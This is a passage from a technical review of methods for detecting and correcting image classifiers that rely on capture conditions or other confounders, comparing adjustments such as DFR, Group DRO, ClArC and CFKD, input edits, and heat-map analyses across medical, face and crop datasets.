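The researchers added no confounding to the follicle pictures, since size and stage are already linked. They made two versions of each of the other datasets. In the two-sided version, 98 percent of one class and 2 percent of the other had the condition. In the one-sided version, the shares were 50 and 2 percent. Each version had 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. Each combination of class and condition is called a group, and every rare group had only eight training pictures and two validation pictures.

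The base models were ResNet18 networks that started from random weights. With the two-sided link, the tissue model correctly classified 99 percent of the validation images but only 55.3 percent of a balanced test set and 9.2 percent of its worst group.

The five adjustments work as follows:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains only the head, on equal numbers of pictures from every group.
- Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors.
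- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's features that distinguishes pictures with the condition from those without it, gives every picture the same value along that direction, and fine-tunes the later layers.
- RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty, λ(∇s · v)², where v is that same direction, ∇s describes how the score s responds to small changes in the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.
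- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) adds generated pictures to the training data, in a way that the section on counterexamples below explains.

The results are average accuracies over the four groups, in percent, when the methods that need group labels received the correct ones:

| Dataset | Base | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
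| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, two-sided | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Tissue, two-sided | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Tissue, one-sided | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
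| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. It did less well on the tissue data, where the condition is most like a recording date because it comes from how a hospital prepared and recorded its samples. With the two-sided link, CFKD's worst-group accuracy was 45.9 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for RR-ClArC and 62.6 percent for P-ClArC. With the one-sided link, CFKD did not improve the average and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. The tissue results probably deserve more weight than the overall ranking when choosing an adjustment for a capture condition.

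Delzer and Bender trained only one base model per dataset, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. The comparison also put DFR at a disadvantage. Its inventors recommend retraining the head on new pictures, but Delzer and Bender used pictures from the original training set so that every method had the same data. In most cases the base model classified all 32 of these pictures correctly, which left almost no errors to learn from. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 pictures and the base model got 81.6 percent of them right, DFR came second.

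### Finding the groups without labels

Four of the five methods need to know which pictures have the condition. The metadata often includes the recording date, but it may not include the particular trace that matters, such as haze. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiments with labels from SpRAy. This method makes a heat map for each picture and groups the maps by spectral clustering, much as Kierdorf and Roscher did with the cauliflowers.

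SpRAy worked almost perfectly on Squares. It produced no usable labels for blond hair, because the pictures tended to cluster by background colour instead of sex. In the two-sided tissue data, it picked out pictures with a black bar across them. In the two-sided smiling data, it assigned 30 non-smiling portraits to the rare group, but only 20 percent of them belonged there.

Even in the successful cases, the researchers had to plot the heat maps in two dimensions and draw the clusters by hand, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They knew what they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. With SpRAy's labels, RR-ClArC's average on the two-sided smiling data fell from 68.7 to 57.0 percent. On the follicles it fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, which is worse than no adjustment.

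### How tuning affects reported success

Most adjustments have settings, such as which layer to change and how long to train. Delzer and Bender chose the settings with the highest average group accuracy on the validation pictures. This method requires group labels, and it works badly when a group has only two pictures. That group's accuracy can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent, and a single picture changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points.

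Suppose a poorly adjusted model gets 30 percent of unusual pictures right. With a two-sided link, it has a 0.8 percent chance of getting all four unusual validation pictures right. P-ClArC had roughly 150 combinations of settings. If every combination produced a model this poor, and the models' errors were independent, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one model got all four right. The errors are not independent, which lowers this figure. Still, the more settings someone tries, the more the best validation result exaggerates the method's success.

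The validation scores in the study were too high. On the one-sided blond data, they were highest when P-ClArC was applied at the first layer, although applying it at the sixth gave the best test result. Poor selection can also make a method look worse than it is. On the follicle data, the chosen version of P-ClArC scored 76.6 percent on the test set, but calculating the direction differently would have given 81.1 percent.

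Delzer and Bender point out that researchers who introduce such methods often tune them on validation sets with plenty of pictures from every group. The published results therefore show what a method can achieve when its user already has unconfounded data, which are usually missing. A cauliflower grower with hundreds of pictures of ripe plants in dull light could simply add them to the training data.

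Some of the improvement in their own comparison may come from how they selected the models. They chose the base models by ordinary validation accuracy, which favors models that rely on the planted condition, but chose most of the adjusted models by average group accuracy. A fairer control would be to continue training the base model without any adjustment and select its best version by average group accuracy too.

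### Generated counterexamples

CFKD, which Sidney Bender and others introduced in 2023, doesn't use group labels, but it needs a teacher. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure in detail. Software alters a training picture until the network changes its prediction, while an image generator keeps the result realistic. The teacher then decides whether the label should have changed. If not, the altered picture goes into the training data with its original label, and the network trains again.

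For example, the software might brighten a picture of an unripe cauliflower until the network classifies the plant as ready. A teacher who sees that the plant is still unripe marks the mistake, and the brightened picture is added to the training data with the label "unripe". Because the method creates the missing combinations, it still works when the confounder and the label are perfectly correlated and the rare groups are empty. DFR and RR-ClArC can't be used in that case.

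However, the comparison with other methods is not quite fair. In most of the experiments in both papers, the teacher was another network trained on data without the planted link, and the other methods had no access to such data. Bender, Delzer and colleagues also found that CFKD improved accuracy when the training data contained no planted link. They think CFKD removed reliance on unknown confounders, but the teacher may instead have passed on what it had learned from its additional data.

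They did test other teachers on a version of Squares with a weaker link. A person and a program given the red square's position both improved the network, though less than the teacher network did. With a teacher that answered at random, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so the extra pictures alone don't explain the improvement.

The method also depends heavily on the image generator. On tissue, the recommended generator raised average accuracy from 55.3 percent to 78.7. Of three alternatives, one left it unchanged and the other two lowered it to 50.8 and 48.4. The benefit was smaller for UNI, a network that other researchers had pretrained on many tissue images. UNI's accuracy was 70.6 percent with only a new head trained on the confounded data, and CFKD raised it to 75.2.

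The 2026 comparison does not independently confirm these results. Its CFKD figures for the follicles and the four two-sided datasets match the 2025 figures to the decimal, and both of its authors worked on the earlier paper. The DFR figures changed from 71.9 to 63.2 percent on tissue and from 73.3 to 82.7 percent on follicles, so differences in set-up can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

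CFKD would be difficult to apply to the cauliflower model because the leaves hide the head, so no one could tell from a generated picture whether the plant was ripe. Delzer and Bender had a similar difficulty with the one-sided tissue data. They could not judge whether the generated pictures were right, so they could not work out why the method had failed.

### Varying how much a network stores

In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) varied how strongly a network encoded a condition, instead of varying the condition only in the data. They trained networks to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays, and added a second head that predicted the patient's age. A setting controlled whether training encouraged the shared backbone to store information about age or discouraged it through gradient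 reversal. They trained 125 networks, five at each of 25 settings.

They measured how much each network stored about age by freezing the backbone and training a new head to predict age. The average error was 6.4 years for a network trained only to predict age and 13.6 years for always guessing the average age, and the networks' errors ranged from close to the first figure to close to the second. They also measured how much each network's error rates changed with age, separately for patients with and without effusion. This second measure is close to the relevance tests because it measures dependence on age given the true label.

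If the networks use age as a shortcut, those that store more information about age should have more unequal error rates. To check this reasoning, Brown and colleagues dropped some patients from the training data to strengthen or remove the link between age and effusion. In the table, a positive correlation means that networks storing more information about age had more unequal error rates.

| Training data | Age gap between classes | Correlation | p |
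|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, stronger link | 11.2 years | 0.67 | < 0.0001 |
| Effusion, balanced | close to 0 | −0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne, in a separate skin study | 18.6 years | 0.18 | 0.075 |

The test correctly detected a strong relationship when the researchers had planted a strong link and none when they had removed it. The experiment also confirmed that networks can store a condition without relying on it. Among networks that could predict age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the error rates of those trained on balanced data changed by an average of 1.6 percent per decade of age. The error rates of those trained with the stronger link changed by 47 percent per decade, even though these networks stored the same amount of information about age.

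Brown and colleagues conclude that the networks used age as a shortcut for effusion in the original data but not for acne. However, the two correlations are almost the same (0.22 and 0.18), and although only one is statistically significant at the usual threshold, the data don't show that the two cases differ.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't measure how strong a shortcut is. It also tests a way of training, not a particular finished network, so it could not show whether reversing some of the cauliflower model's predictions had helped. It would be more useful for choosing between ways of fine-tuning. For example, researchers could add a head that predicts the recording date and see whether networks that store less about the date make errors that vary less from date to date.

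In these experiments, balancing the data also worked better as an adjustment than gradient reversal. With the stronger link, gradient reversal roughly halved the inequality in error rates but slightly reduced accuracy. Training on balanced data gave more equal error rates than training on the original data, with almost the same average AUC (0.883, compared with 0.882 for the original data).

### Fine-tuning on the scanner used for testing

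An adjusted model can seem less dependent on capture conditions because its training data included the test conditions. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) created this situation on purpose with pictures of white blood cells. They fine-tuned DINOv2-S, a general-purpose image network, to recognise five cell types in pictures from one scanner. They then trained a new classifier on the network's features, using pictures from a different source, and tested it on several scanners.

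Fine-tuning raised macro-F1 from 0.497 to 0.778 (a gain of 0.281) on the scanner used for fine-tuning, and from 0.614 to 0.761 (a gain of 0.148) on a scanner the network had not seen. Someone who tested only the first scanner would have overestimated how much fine-tuning helped with new equipment.

Sharma and Tapadiva repeated the experiment with each of three scanners as the test scanner. The gain from fine-tuning on the test scanner exceeded the average gain from fine-tuning on one of the other two by 0.128, 0.121 and 0.059. They report gains of both 0.281 and 0.317 for the same pair of fine-tuning and test scanners, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. For the third scanner, the gain from fine-tuning on one of the other scanners (0.325) was as large as the gain from fine-tuning on its own pictures (0.321).

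The experiment did not build in a link between scanner and cell type, and the images also differed in staining and laboratory. Sharma and Tapadiva point out that fine-tuning taught the network to recognise blood cells as well as exposing it to a scanner. The experiment still suggests a simple check for recording dates. Researchers can fine-tune on some dates, then compare the improvement on unseen plants from those dates with the improvement on dates left out of fine-tuning.

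### From a planted signal to a recording date

A date differs from most planted signals in ways that affect both the base model and the adjustment. Networks tend to use simple clues, so they can rely more on a watermark or a bright background than on a faint mixture of haze, shadow and sensor wear. In the 2026 comparison, the base model for Squares with the two-sided link did little better than chance on the balanced test, while the base model for blond hair, where the condition was a person's sex, reached 72.7 percent.

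But a condition that a model relies on less can also be harder to remove. RR-ClArC improved the average by 28.5 points on the two-sided Squares data and by only 1.8 points on the two-sided blond data. The method assumes that a single direction in the network's features represents the condition. This is plausible for background brightness but less so for a date, which may leave several unrelated traces. For each dataset in the comparison, the researchers set out to remove only one confounder.

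The field-strength experiment shows that a signal can look faint to people but be easy for a network to detect, so researchers can't judge by eye whether a planted signal is as strong as the real one. They could instead compare how accurately a small network identifies the planted condition with how accurately it identifies the recording date, using pictures with the same label.

An adjustment that fails on a crude signal may still work on a subtler one. DFR barely helped with the two-sided Squares data but was the best method on the one-sided tissue data. Delzer and Bender suggest that the head is a poor place to correct for a simple condition such as brightness, because a network may process it in its early layers.

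Unlike a watermark, a date also carries legitimate information, so an adjustment that removes every trace of it may remove signs of growth. The study by Brown and colleagues comes closest to this problem among those described here, because age can affect both the risk of disease and the appearance of an X-ray. But they could find older and younger patients with and without the disease, whereas the last cauliflower flight seems to include only ready plants.

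The most relevant planted signal for the cauliflower model would resemble the real differences between flights. Researchers could measure how much brightness and colour vary between flights and add differences of that size to pictures from a single flight, varying how strongly the added differences are linked to ripeness. They could then train the model, reverse predictions in its worst cluster as before, and run the relevance tests on 194 test pictures. If accuracy clearly fell when the link was reversed, but the tests often failed to detect the model's reliance on the planted signal, their negative result for the real date would be weak evidence.

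## Editing the capture condition in the input

Relevance tests and balanced test sets compare pictures of different plants, so a difference in the model's scores may come from something other than the capture condition. Suppose instead that someone brightens a picture of an unripe cauliflower and runs the original and the brightened version through the model. The plant, its age and the soil around it are the same in both. If the score rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the brightening caused the rise, because the model calculates its score only from the picture.

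Penzel and Denzler (2025), in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, edit the input because observed data alone generally can't show what an intervention would do. An edit also shows the effect on the model's prediction for a single picture, and it can supply combinations that the data lack, such as an unripe cauliflower plant in the light of the last flight.

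### Where edited pictures come from

The project page for *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2026), the published version of the study, recommends recording the same object again whenever possible. A farm could photograph its plants in sunshine and again an hour later under cloud. The plants would hardly have grown, but shadows, colour and all other effects of the light would change together. Pictures that already exist can't be retaken this way.

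The next best choice is a designed edit, in which a program changes the brightness or pastes an object into the picture. The researcher knows exactly which pixels changed, but the result may be unrealistic. For example, multiplying all pixel values by 0.7 darkens a picture, but a cloud would also soften the shadows.

The last option is a generative editor, which follows an instruction such as "change the fur color to black". The editor that Penzel and Denzler used is a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing predicted noise in many small steps. At each step it predicts the noise with and without the instruction, and combines the predictions. In simplified form,

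ē = e(without) + s · [e(with) − e(without)]

A larger s makes the result follow the instruction more strongly. Raising s in small steps gives a series of pictures in which, for example, a light-furred dog gradually turns black.

### Measuring the response to a gradual edit

Penzel and Denzler summarise the model's response to such a series with the expected property gradient magnitude:

E[|∇_X F|] = (1/N) Σ_x |∇_x F(I_x)|

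Here I_x is the picture edited to level x, F(I_x) is the model's output, N is the number of levels, and ∇_x is the change in output per step, estimated from neighbouring pictures. If the outputs at five brightness levels are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, the change per step at the middle level is (0.7 − 0.3)/2 = 0.2. The changes at all five levels are 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1, so the score is 0.14.

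With only two levels, the score is the absolute difference between the two outputs. More levels can reveal a response that reverses partway through the edit. Penzel and Denzler's example is an age-estimation model that treats grey hair as a sign of age but platinum blond hair as a sign of youth. If the outputs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.24 even though the first and last outputs are equal. Scores are comparable only for the same series of edits, because dividing an edit into twice as many steps roughly halves the score.

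The significance test shuffles the outputs among the levels 10,000 times and recalculates the score each time. The null hypothesis is that the outputs are in no particular order. But a network's output normally changes gradually when its input does, so almost any gradual edit should pass this test, whether or not the network has learned anything about the property being edited.

One of their experiments confirms this. They gradually turned a young person's hair grey in a photograph and tested networks being trained to distinguish young from old faces, before training and after each of 100 passes through the data. For four of the eight networks that started from random weights, all 101 results were significant, including the one from before training. Before training, these networks can't have learned to associate grey hair with age. The size of a response relative to the response to a harmless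 edit is therefore more informative than its significance.

### Cats, dogs and fur colour

To check their method on a known confounder, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. One saw the full dataset. The "dark cats" model saw only dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs, and the "dark dogs" model saw only the opposite combination. These are their accuracies in percent:

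| Model | Full test set | Dark cats, light dogs | Dark dogs, light cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 90.71 | 92.52 | 89.22 |
| Dark cats | 69.40 | 93.92 | 45.78 |
| Dark dogs | 70.93 | 48.45 | 92.75 |

Both biased models did worse than guessing when the link was reversed. Penzel and Denzler then edited a picture of a light-furred dog, turning its fur black in one series and darkening the background in another.

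| Model | Fur: gradient score | Fur: decision changed | Background: gradient score | Background: decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.0099 | no | 0.00060 | no |
| Dark cats | 0.0109 | yes | 0.00006 | no |
| Dark dogs | 0.0110 | yes | 0.00013 | no |

All six responses were significant. The fur series had 92 pictures, so an output that moved steadily from 0 to 1 would score about 0.011. The biased models' outputs therefore moved all the way from one answer to the other. The unbiased model's score is close to theirs. It implies that the output moved by about 0.9 in total, but the output never crossed 0.5, so it must have gone up and down. For this picture, whether the decision changed distinguishes the models much better than the gradient score does.

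The models differ more clearly in averages over many pictures. In the 2026 version, Penzel and Denzler report average scores for all the dark-furred cats in the test set of 0.0015 for the unbiased model, 0.0047 for the dark cats model and 0.0031 for the dark dogs model. In the three other groups of animals, the biased models scored 2.5 to 4 times as high as the unbiased one, according to the supplement to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior*.

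The unbiased model's score for "cat" still rose as the dog turned black. Its training data can't easily explain this, because they contained slightly more dark dogs (1,864) than dark cats (1,740). Perhaps black fur hides details such as the shape of the muzzle. Darkening a cauliflower picture could also hide the edges of the leaves, so a response to darkening doesn't prove that a model has learned a link between light and ripeness. A reference model trained on data without that link shows how much response to expect from darkening alone.

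Penzel and Denzler also ran three conditional independence tests on these models. Runge's test indicated that every model used both fur colour and background. The Hilbert-Schmidt test indicated that none used either, although the accuracies clearly show that the biased models relied on fur colour. The majority vote therefore always matched the third test, partial correlation, which indicated that the biased models used the background and the unbiased one did not.

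Editing the single dog picture gave the opposite order, with the unbiased model responding most to the background. One possible reason is that dark-furred animals tend to appear in darker pictures, so a model that uses fur colour seems to use the background too. In another ten dog and ten cat pictures, the dark cats model again barely responded to the background. The dark dogs model responded less than the unbiased one in the dog pictures but more in the cat pictures.

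### Pasted patches and a turntable

Earlier dependence tests had already linked the outputs of skin-lesion models to the coloured patches in some benign pictures. To measure the effect directly, Penzel and Denzler blended patches into ten pictures of melanomas, making them gradually more opaque. They used five patches for each picture and tested four types of network, with these average gradient scores:

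| Network | Trained without patches | Trained with patches in half the benign pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 |

When patches were added to pictures of melanomas, three of the four networks trained with patches switched, on average, from predicting melanoma to predicting a harmless mole. The exception was ViT-B/16. The problem was much less apparent in ordinary testing, where the accuracy of these networks was only 4 to 8 points lower on a test set without patches than on one where half the benign pictures had them. The archive has no melanomas with patches, so no selection of its pictures could have revealed the dangerous error of calling a melanoma harmless.

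Penzel and Denzler also tried recording objects again, photographing a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus through a full turn on a turntable. They measured how well CLIP, a network that compares pictures with text, matched the photographs to descriptions of each animal. The stegosaurus matched its descriptions best from the side and worst from the front or back. CLIP's responses to rotation were all significant, but it identified the right animal at every angle. Rotation also changes which parts of a toy are visible, so some response is reasonable.

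### Patches removed and inserted, before and after a correction

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, used edits to evaluate an adjustment. Their data came from the same archive, and 8,973 of the 19,298 benign pictures had coloured patches. They trained a standard network, VGG16, changing only its final layers. To correct the classifier, they used a program to replace the patches in the training pictures with generated skin, a technique called inpainting, and then trained the classifier again.

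Patches were removed from benign test pictures by inpainting, and patches were pasted into 361 malignant test pictures. Pictures where a pasted patch overlapped the lesion were left out.

| Edit | Result | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch removed, benign | Average change in probability | 0.268 | 0.044 |
| Patch removed, benign | Diagnosis changed | 21.1% | 0.6% |
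| Patch inserted, malignant | Average change in probability | 0.462 | 0.206 |
| Patch inserted, malignant | Diagnosis changed | 69.5% | 33.5% |

The correction looks almost perfect when tested only by removing patches, but inserting them shows that about half the problem remains. With patches inserted, the share of malignant lesions recognised by the original classifier fell from 88.6 to 19.1 percent, while the retrained classifier's share fell from 83.9 to 51.2 percent. The two classifiers performed similarly on the full, unedited test set, so ordinary accuracy would not have shown the difference.

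The classifier was retrained on images without patches, so a learned link between patches and benign lesions can hardly explain its response. To check whether the patches had covered something important, Nauta and colleagues filled the same areas with generated skin, which did not cause such large drops. They suspect that the classifier is unreliable on images with patches because it was not trained on any.

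Yet the networks that Penzel and Denzler trained without patches barely responded to them. The difference may come from the frozen layers in VGG16, which had learned from everyday photographs, where large areas of colour are often informative. Penzel and Denzler also tested only ten melanomas, all of which the networks had classified correctly before the edit.

As a control, Nauta and colleagues inpainted random areas of pictures that had no patches. This lowered the share of malignant lesions that the original classifier recognised from 90.2 to 87.0 percent, partly because some of the inpainted areas covered the lesion. The retrained classifier's share fell from 86.8 to 79.3 percent. Both classifiers received the same pictures, so covered lesions don't readily explain why the retrained classifier's share fell more than twice as far.

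One explanation for the larger drop is that the model may have begun to treat inpainting as a sign of a benign lesion, because every inpainted picture in its training data was benign. Nauta and colleagues mention this risk but see little evidence of it. As a remedy, they propose also inpainting random areas of the training pictures. The larger drop suggests the risk deserves more attention.

### Removing the subject instead

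The opposite edit removes the subject the model should classify and keeps everything else. If a classifier can still predict the label from bare soil or silence, the rest of the recording contains information about the label.

In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) applied this idea to five collections of clinical speech. Earlier researchers had identified Alzheimer's disease in another collection with almost 100 percent accuracy using only the silent parts. Jouaiti and Ma used software to cut out the speech, joined the remaining pieces, and trained new classifiers on them. They also trained separate classifiers on the full recordings and on only the first second, which often contains no speech from the participant. The table gives weighted F1, an accuracy measure in which larger classes count for more. The ranges cover three ways of converting sound into features.

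| Collection and task | Full recording | First second | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO, dysarthria (a speech disorder) | 0.72–0.87 | 0.75–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 |
| DAIC-WoZ, depression | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 |
| MDVR-KCL, Parkinson's disease | 0.74–0.87 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.46–0.59 |
| Neurovoz, Parkinson's disease | 0.69–0.75 | 0.68–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 |
| UCLASS, recording site | 0.68–0.85 | 0.60–0.71 | 0.71–0.89 |

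Jouaiti and Ma write that silence often did as well as full recordings or better. For the four medical tasks, this was true in 5 of 12 comparisons, all of them in TORGO and DAIC-WoZ. The evidence from both datasets is weaker than it looks. TORGO has 15 speakers, so a test set containing a fifth of them has only three. In DAIC-WoZ, 76 percent of participants are not depressed, so a classifier that labeled everyone not depressed would score about 0.66.

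Neurovoz may be the more worrying case. It has similar numbers of patients and healthy speakers, recorded with the same equipment according to its protocol, yet silence alone scored 0.65 to 0.71. After noise reduction, silence scored 0.48 to 0.62 while full recordings still scored 0.68 to 0.74, as one would hope from a correction. But noise reduction did not help everywhere. With one set of features, the score for silence in MDVR-KCL rose from 0.52 to 0.87.

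Silence may also contain legitimate information about dysarthria, which can affect breathing. Cutting the plant out of a cauliflower picture would cause a similar problem, since the hole would show the plant's size. Covering the same large area in every picture would avoid this.

Because Jouaiti and Ma trained a new classifier for each kind of input, they tested the datasets and not any particular model. To compare a base and an adjusted model, a researcher could give both the same pictures without plants and see how well their scores still predict ripeness. However, such pictures would be unfamiliar to both models, so the scores might be erratic.

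### Comparing the base and adjusted models

The two models should receive exactly the same originals and edits. For each picture i, the response is

Δ_i = f(edited picture i) − f(original picture i)

In an invented example, brightening 100 pictures of unripe plants changes the base model's decision to "ready" for 18 pictures and the adjusted model's for four, with three pictures in both groups. Brightening therefore changes only the base model's decision for 15 pictures and only the adjusted model's for one. If the models were equally sensitive to light, each of those 16 pictures would be equally likely to affect either model, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0005.

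Researchers should also report the average absolute value of Δ_i, because a score can change without changing the decision. If they average the signed values, a rise of 0.3 for one picture and a fall of 0.3 for another cancel out. The edits should be no larger than the differences between real recording dates, because a model may behave oddly on pictures far brighter than any it was trained on.

A second edit that should change the score, such as replacing the plant with a much younger one, would show whether the adjustment has only pulled all scores towards 0.5. If the model's responses to the light edit and the plant edit both shrink by 70 percent, the model still relies on light as much as before, relative to the plant.

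Results for one picture or one version of a network can mislead. In the grey-hair experiment by Penzel and Denzler, a pre-trained DenseNet121 always classified the unedited face correctly, but its response to grey hair fluctuated strongly during training. The edit changed its decision at 86 of the 101 points tested. For a second face, none of the networks responded much, perhaps because they relied on the person's makeup. A comparison therefore needs many pictures and, for adjustments that involve training, several training runs.

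This approach would be especially useful for the cauliflower model, whose adjustment can flatten the average trend without making the model less sensitive to light. The gradient score ignores the direction of a change, so reversing the scores in a cluster can't hide how brightening a picture in that cluster affects its score. Each edited picture would have to go through the whole procedure, including a new heat map and a new cluster assignment.

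### Edits that change too much or too little

Generative editors often make changes that nobody requested. When Penzel and Denzler asked for a different background, the editor sometimes changed the animal more than the background, or replaced the animal with a different subject. They switched to a designed edit that darkened or brightened the edges of the picture, but they suspect that this also affected some of the animals.

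*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that even minor edits can bring spurious changes, because image-editing models learn from pictures in which properties occur together. A model told to make a cauliflower picture look as if it was taken in September might also make the plant bigger. Using the tested classifier to guide the editing can also cause spurious changes. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), a single classifier-guided edit changed a person's hair colour, gender and makeup.

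Researchers can screen the edited pictures before using them. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) requires enough change inside the intended area and little outside it. That works for a pasted patch but not for a change in lighting, which affects the whole picture. There, one could measure the plant's leaf area before and after the edit and reject pictures in which it changed. *CPathOGen* (2026), a study of edited tissue images, also checks that the requested change is detectable. Without this check, a failed edit could make a model look insensitive to the capture condition.

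An edited image can pass quality checks and still differ from a real photograph. *How Many Visual Levers Drive Urban Perception?* (2026) checks each edited street scene for realism and three other qualities, but uses the changes in model output only to rank the edits, because the model was not tuned on edited images.

Researchers cannot edit the recording date, only the traces it leaves in an image, so they have to identify each trace they want to alter, such as brightness, colour or a defective pixel. An adjusted model might no longer respond to any of these but still respond to haze. Recording the same plants again in different weather would change many effects of lighting at once, including unknown ones, but would not test for the effects of camera ageing. Photographing the plants on the same day with an old and a new camera of the same make and model would help test for those, although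 any two cameras also differ in ways unrelated to age.

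## Heat maps and probes of the network's internal features

Editing a picture can show that a model responds to light, but not which parts of the picture or the network produce the response. Researchers often use heat maps and probes to find those parts, and compare the results before and after an adjustment. Both methods work better for a visible artefact in one place than for a recording date.

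### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

The heat maps in the cauliflower study came from a method introduced in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016), which adds up weighted grids, each recording where a certain pattern occurs, and sets negative values to zero. To find the weight of a grid A_k, the software calculates how much the chosen class's raw score y would rise if each cell of the grid rose slightly, and averages the results over the n cells:

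a_k = (1/n) Σ_ij ∂y / ∂A_k,ij

Suppose field staff put yellow pegs next to some ripe plants, and the network has two 2×2 grids. One grid records leaf texture and has the value 4 in both upper cells. The other records yellow and has the value 5 in the lower right cell, where the peg is. If the weights for "ready" are 0.5 and 0.8, the map has the value 2 in each upper cell and 4 at the peg. The peg's cell has half of the map's total value (usually called relevance) but covers a quarter of the picture.

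Suppose fine-tuning then reduces the weight of the yellow grid to 0.1. The value at the peg falls to 0.5, and the peg's share of the relevance falls from 50 to 11 percent. If relevance were spread evenly over the map, the peg would have 25 percent. Researchers usually compare this share before and after an adjustment, and they can calculate it for an artefact or for the whole background.

However, the share is only relative. If fine-tuning had instead doubled the weight of leaf texture, the peg's share would have fallen to 33 percent even though the peg added as much to the score as before. Both maps must also show the same class. The method sets evidence against a class to zero, so a map for "not ready" would omit the peg. The maps are also coarse. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, they have 14 by 14 cells, which is far too few to show a defective pixel.

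### Chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning

In *When Fine-Tuning Changes the Evidence* (2026), Elangovan and Ting examined how heat maps change when a network learns to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as tuberculosis and COVID-19. They give detailed figures in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (2026). They trained three networks in two phases, first only the head and then deeper layers too, and compared a version from each phase.

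The AUC rose from about 0.97 to above 0.99. To separate changes in the maps from corrected errors, Elangovan and Ting used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly in both phases. They scaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and marked the area above 0.2. The overlap is the area marked in both phases divided by the area marked in either. They also calculated the correlation between the two maps. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are variants of Grad-CAM.

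| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |

Measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable heat maps with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 has the most stable with Grad-CAM++. For InceptionV3 on COVID-19 images, the overlap was 0.720 with one method and 0.404 with the other. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the heat-map method.

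The correlations make the results even harder to interpret, because with either method they rank the networks in exactly the reverse order of the overlaps. One possible reason is that broad maps overlap heavily regardless of what they highlight. Two unrelated areas that each cover 87 percent of a picture have an expected overlap of about 0.77.

Elangovan and Ting also report that the maps stayed in roughly the same place. But their centres moved by 9 to 14 percent of the image diagonal on average, or 13 to 20 percent of the width of a square image, which seems a considerable shift on a chest X-ray.

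None of these figures measures whether fine-tuning made the networks rely more or less on a capture condition. Elangovan and Ting note that they measured consistency, not clinical correctness. The overlap would be the same whether a map moved from a scanner label to the lungs or from the lungs to the label. It would help to know the overlap between two training runs of the same kind, which would show how much maps vary without any adjustment.

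Stable heat maps are no more conclusive, because an adjustment that changes very little will leave both the map and the model's reliance on capture conditions as they were. *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology* (2026) compares heat maps of the same tissue images before and after networks adapt to new data. The highlighted regions split, moved or grew with some methods, but stayed stable across hospitals with methods that froze most of the network. The paper warns that stable explanations do not guarantee safe adaptation.

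### Heat maps of models with a known confounder

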